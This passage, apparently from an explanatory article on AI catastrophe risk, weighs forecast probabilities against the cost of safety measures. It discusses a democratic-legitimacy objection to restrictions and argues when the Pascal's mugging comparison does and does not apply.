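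Governments can also ask whether the risk is above some threshold, which is easier than estimating it. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The measure is worth its price if the risk is above 1 in 5,000. Someone who opposes it because of its cost must believe the risk is lower than that or the measure would work less well than claimed. All the panel's forecasts for 2050 are well above this threshold, but the lowest of Freitas-Groff's estimates is below it.

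Narayanan and Kapoor make an argument that better arithmetic can't answer. They hold that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes an explanation to those its restrictions harm. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them for their own decisions. Their argument is strongest against measures that would take a great deal from some people, such as a ban on openly released models. It has much less force against paying for research or better computer security, since governments often spend money to guard against uncertain dangers without first agreeing on a probability.

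### Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes compare arguments about AI catastrophe to "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses a tiny, unsupported probability of a vast loss to dictate what others should do. In a typical version, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for $100 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he refuses. The passer-by thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real. Multiplying that probability by a trillion deaths gives an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so he apparently ought to pay. If he lowers the probability, the stranger can threaten more people.

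Most of the estimates above are far too high to fit that description. A 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people means at least 16 million expected deaths. Even Freitas-Groff's lowest figure for extinction, 1 in 10,000, implies about 800,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Neither calculation relies on an invented number of victims, and governments take precautions against much smaller risks. Freitas-Groff also concludes that the risk from superhuman AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging.

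Some arguments about AI are closer to Pascal's mugging. Suppose someone accepts that the risk of extinction is only one in a billion but counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future. The expected loss is then 10 million lives. If they count only the people alive today, it is eight lives. The recommendation depends almost entirely on the assumed number of future people, which the speaker can increase freely, just as the stranger could increase the size of the threat.

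The estimates are more open to criticism for being poorly supported than for being small. A survey answer of 1% may only mean "unlikely", since people find it hard to judge probabilities close to zero. The 2026 panel did better, with a median of 0.08% for 2030 under slow progress, but the experts could not derive that figure from a record or a tested theory either. The same objection applies to a confident claim that the risk is one in a billion, which would also need a record or a theory to support it.
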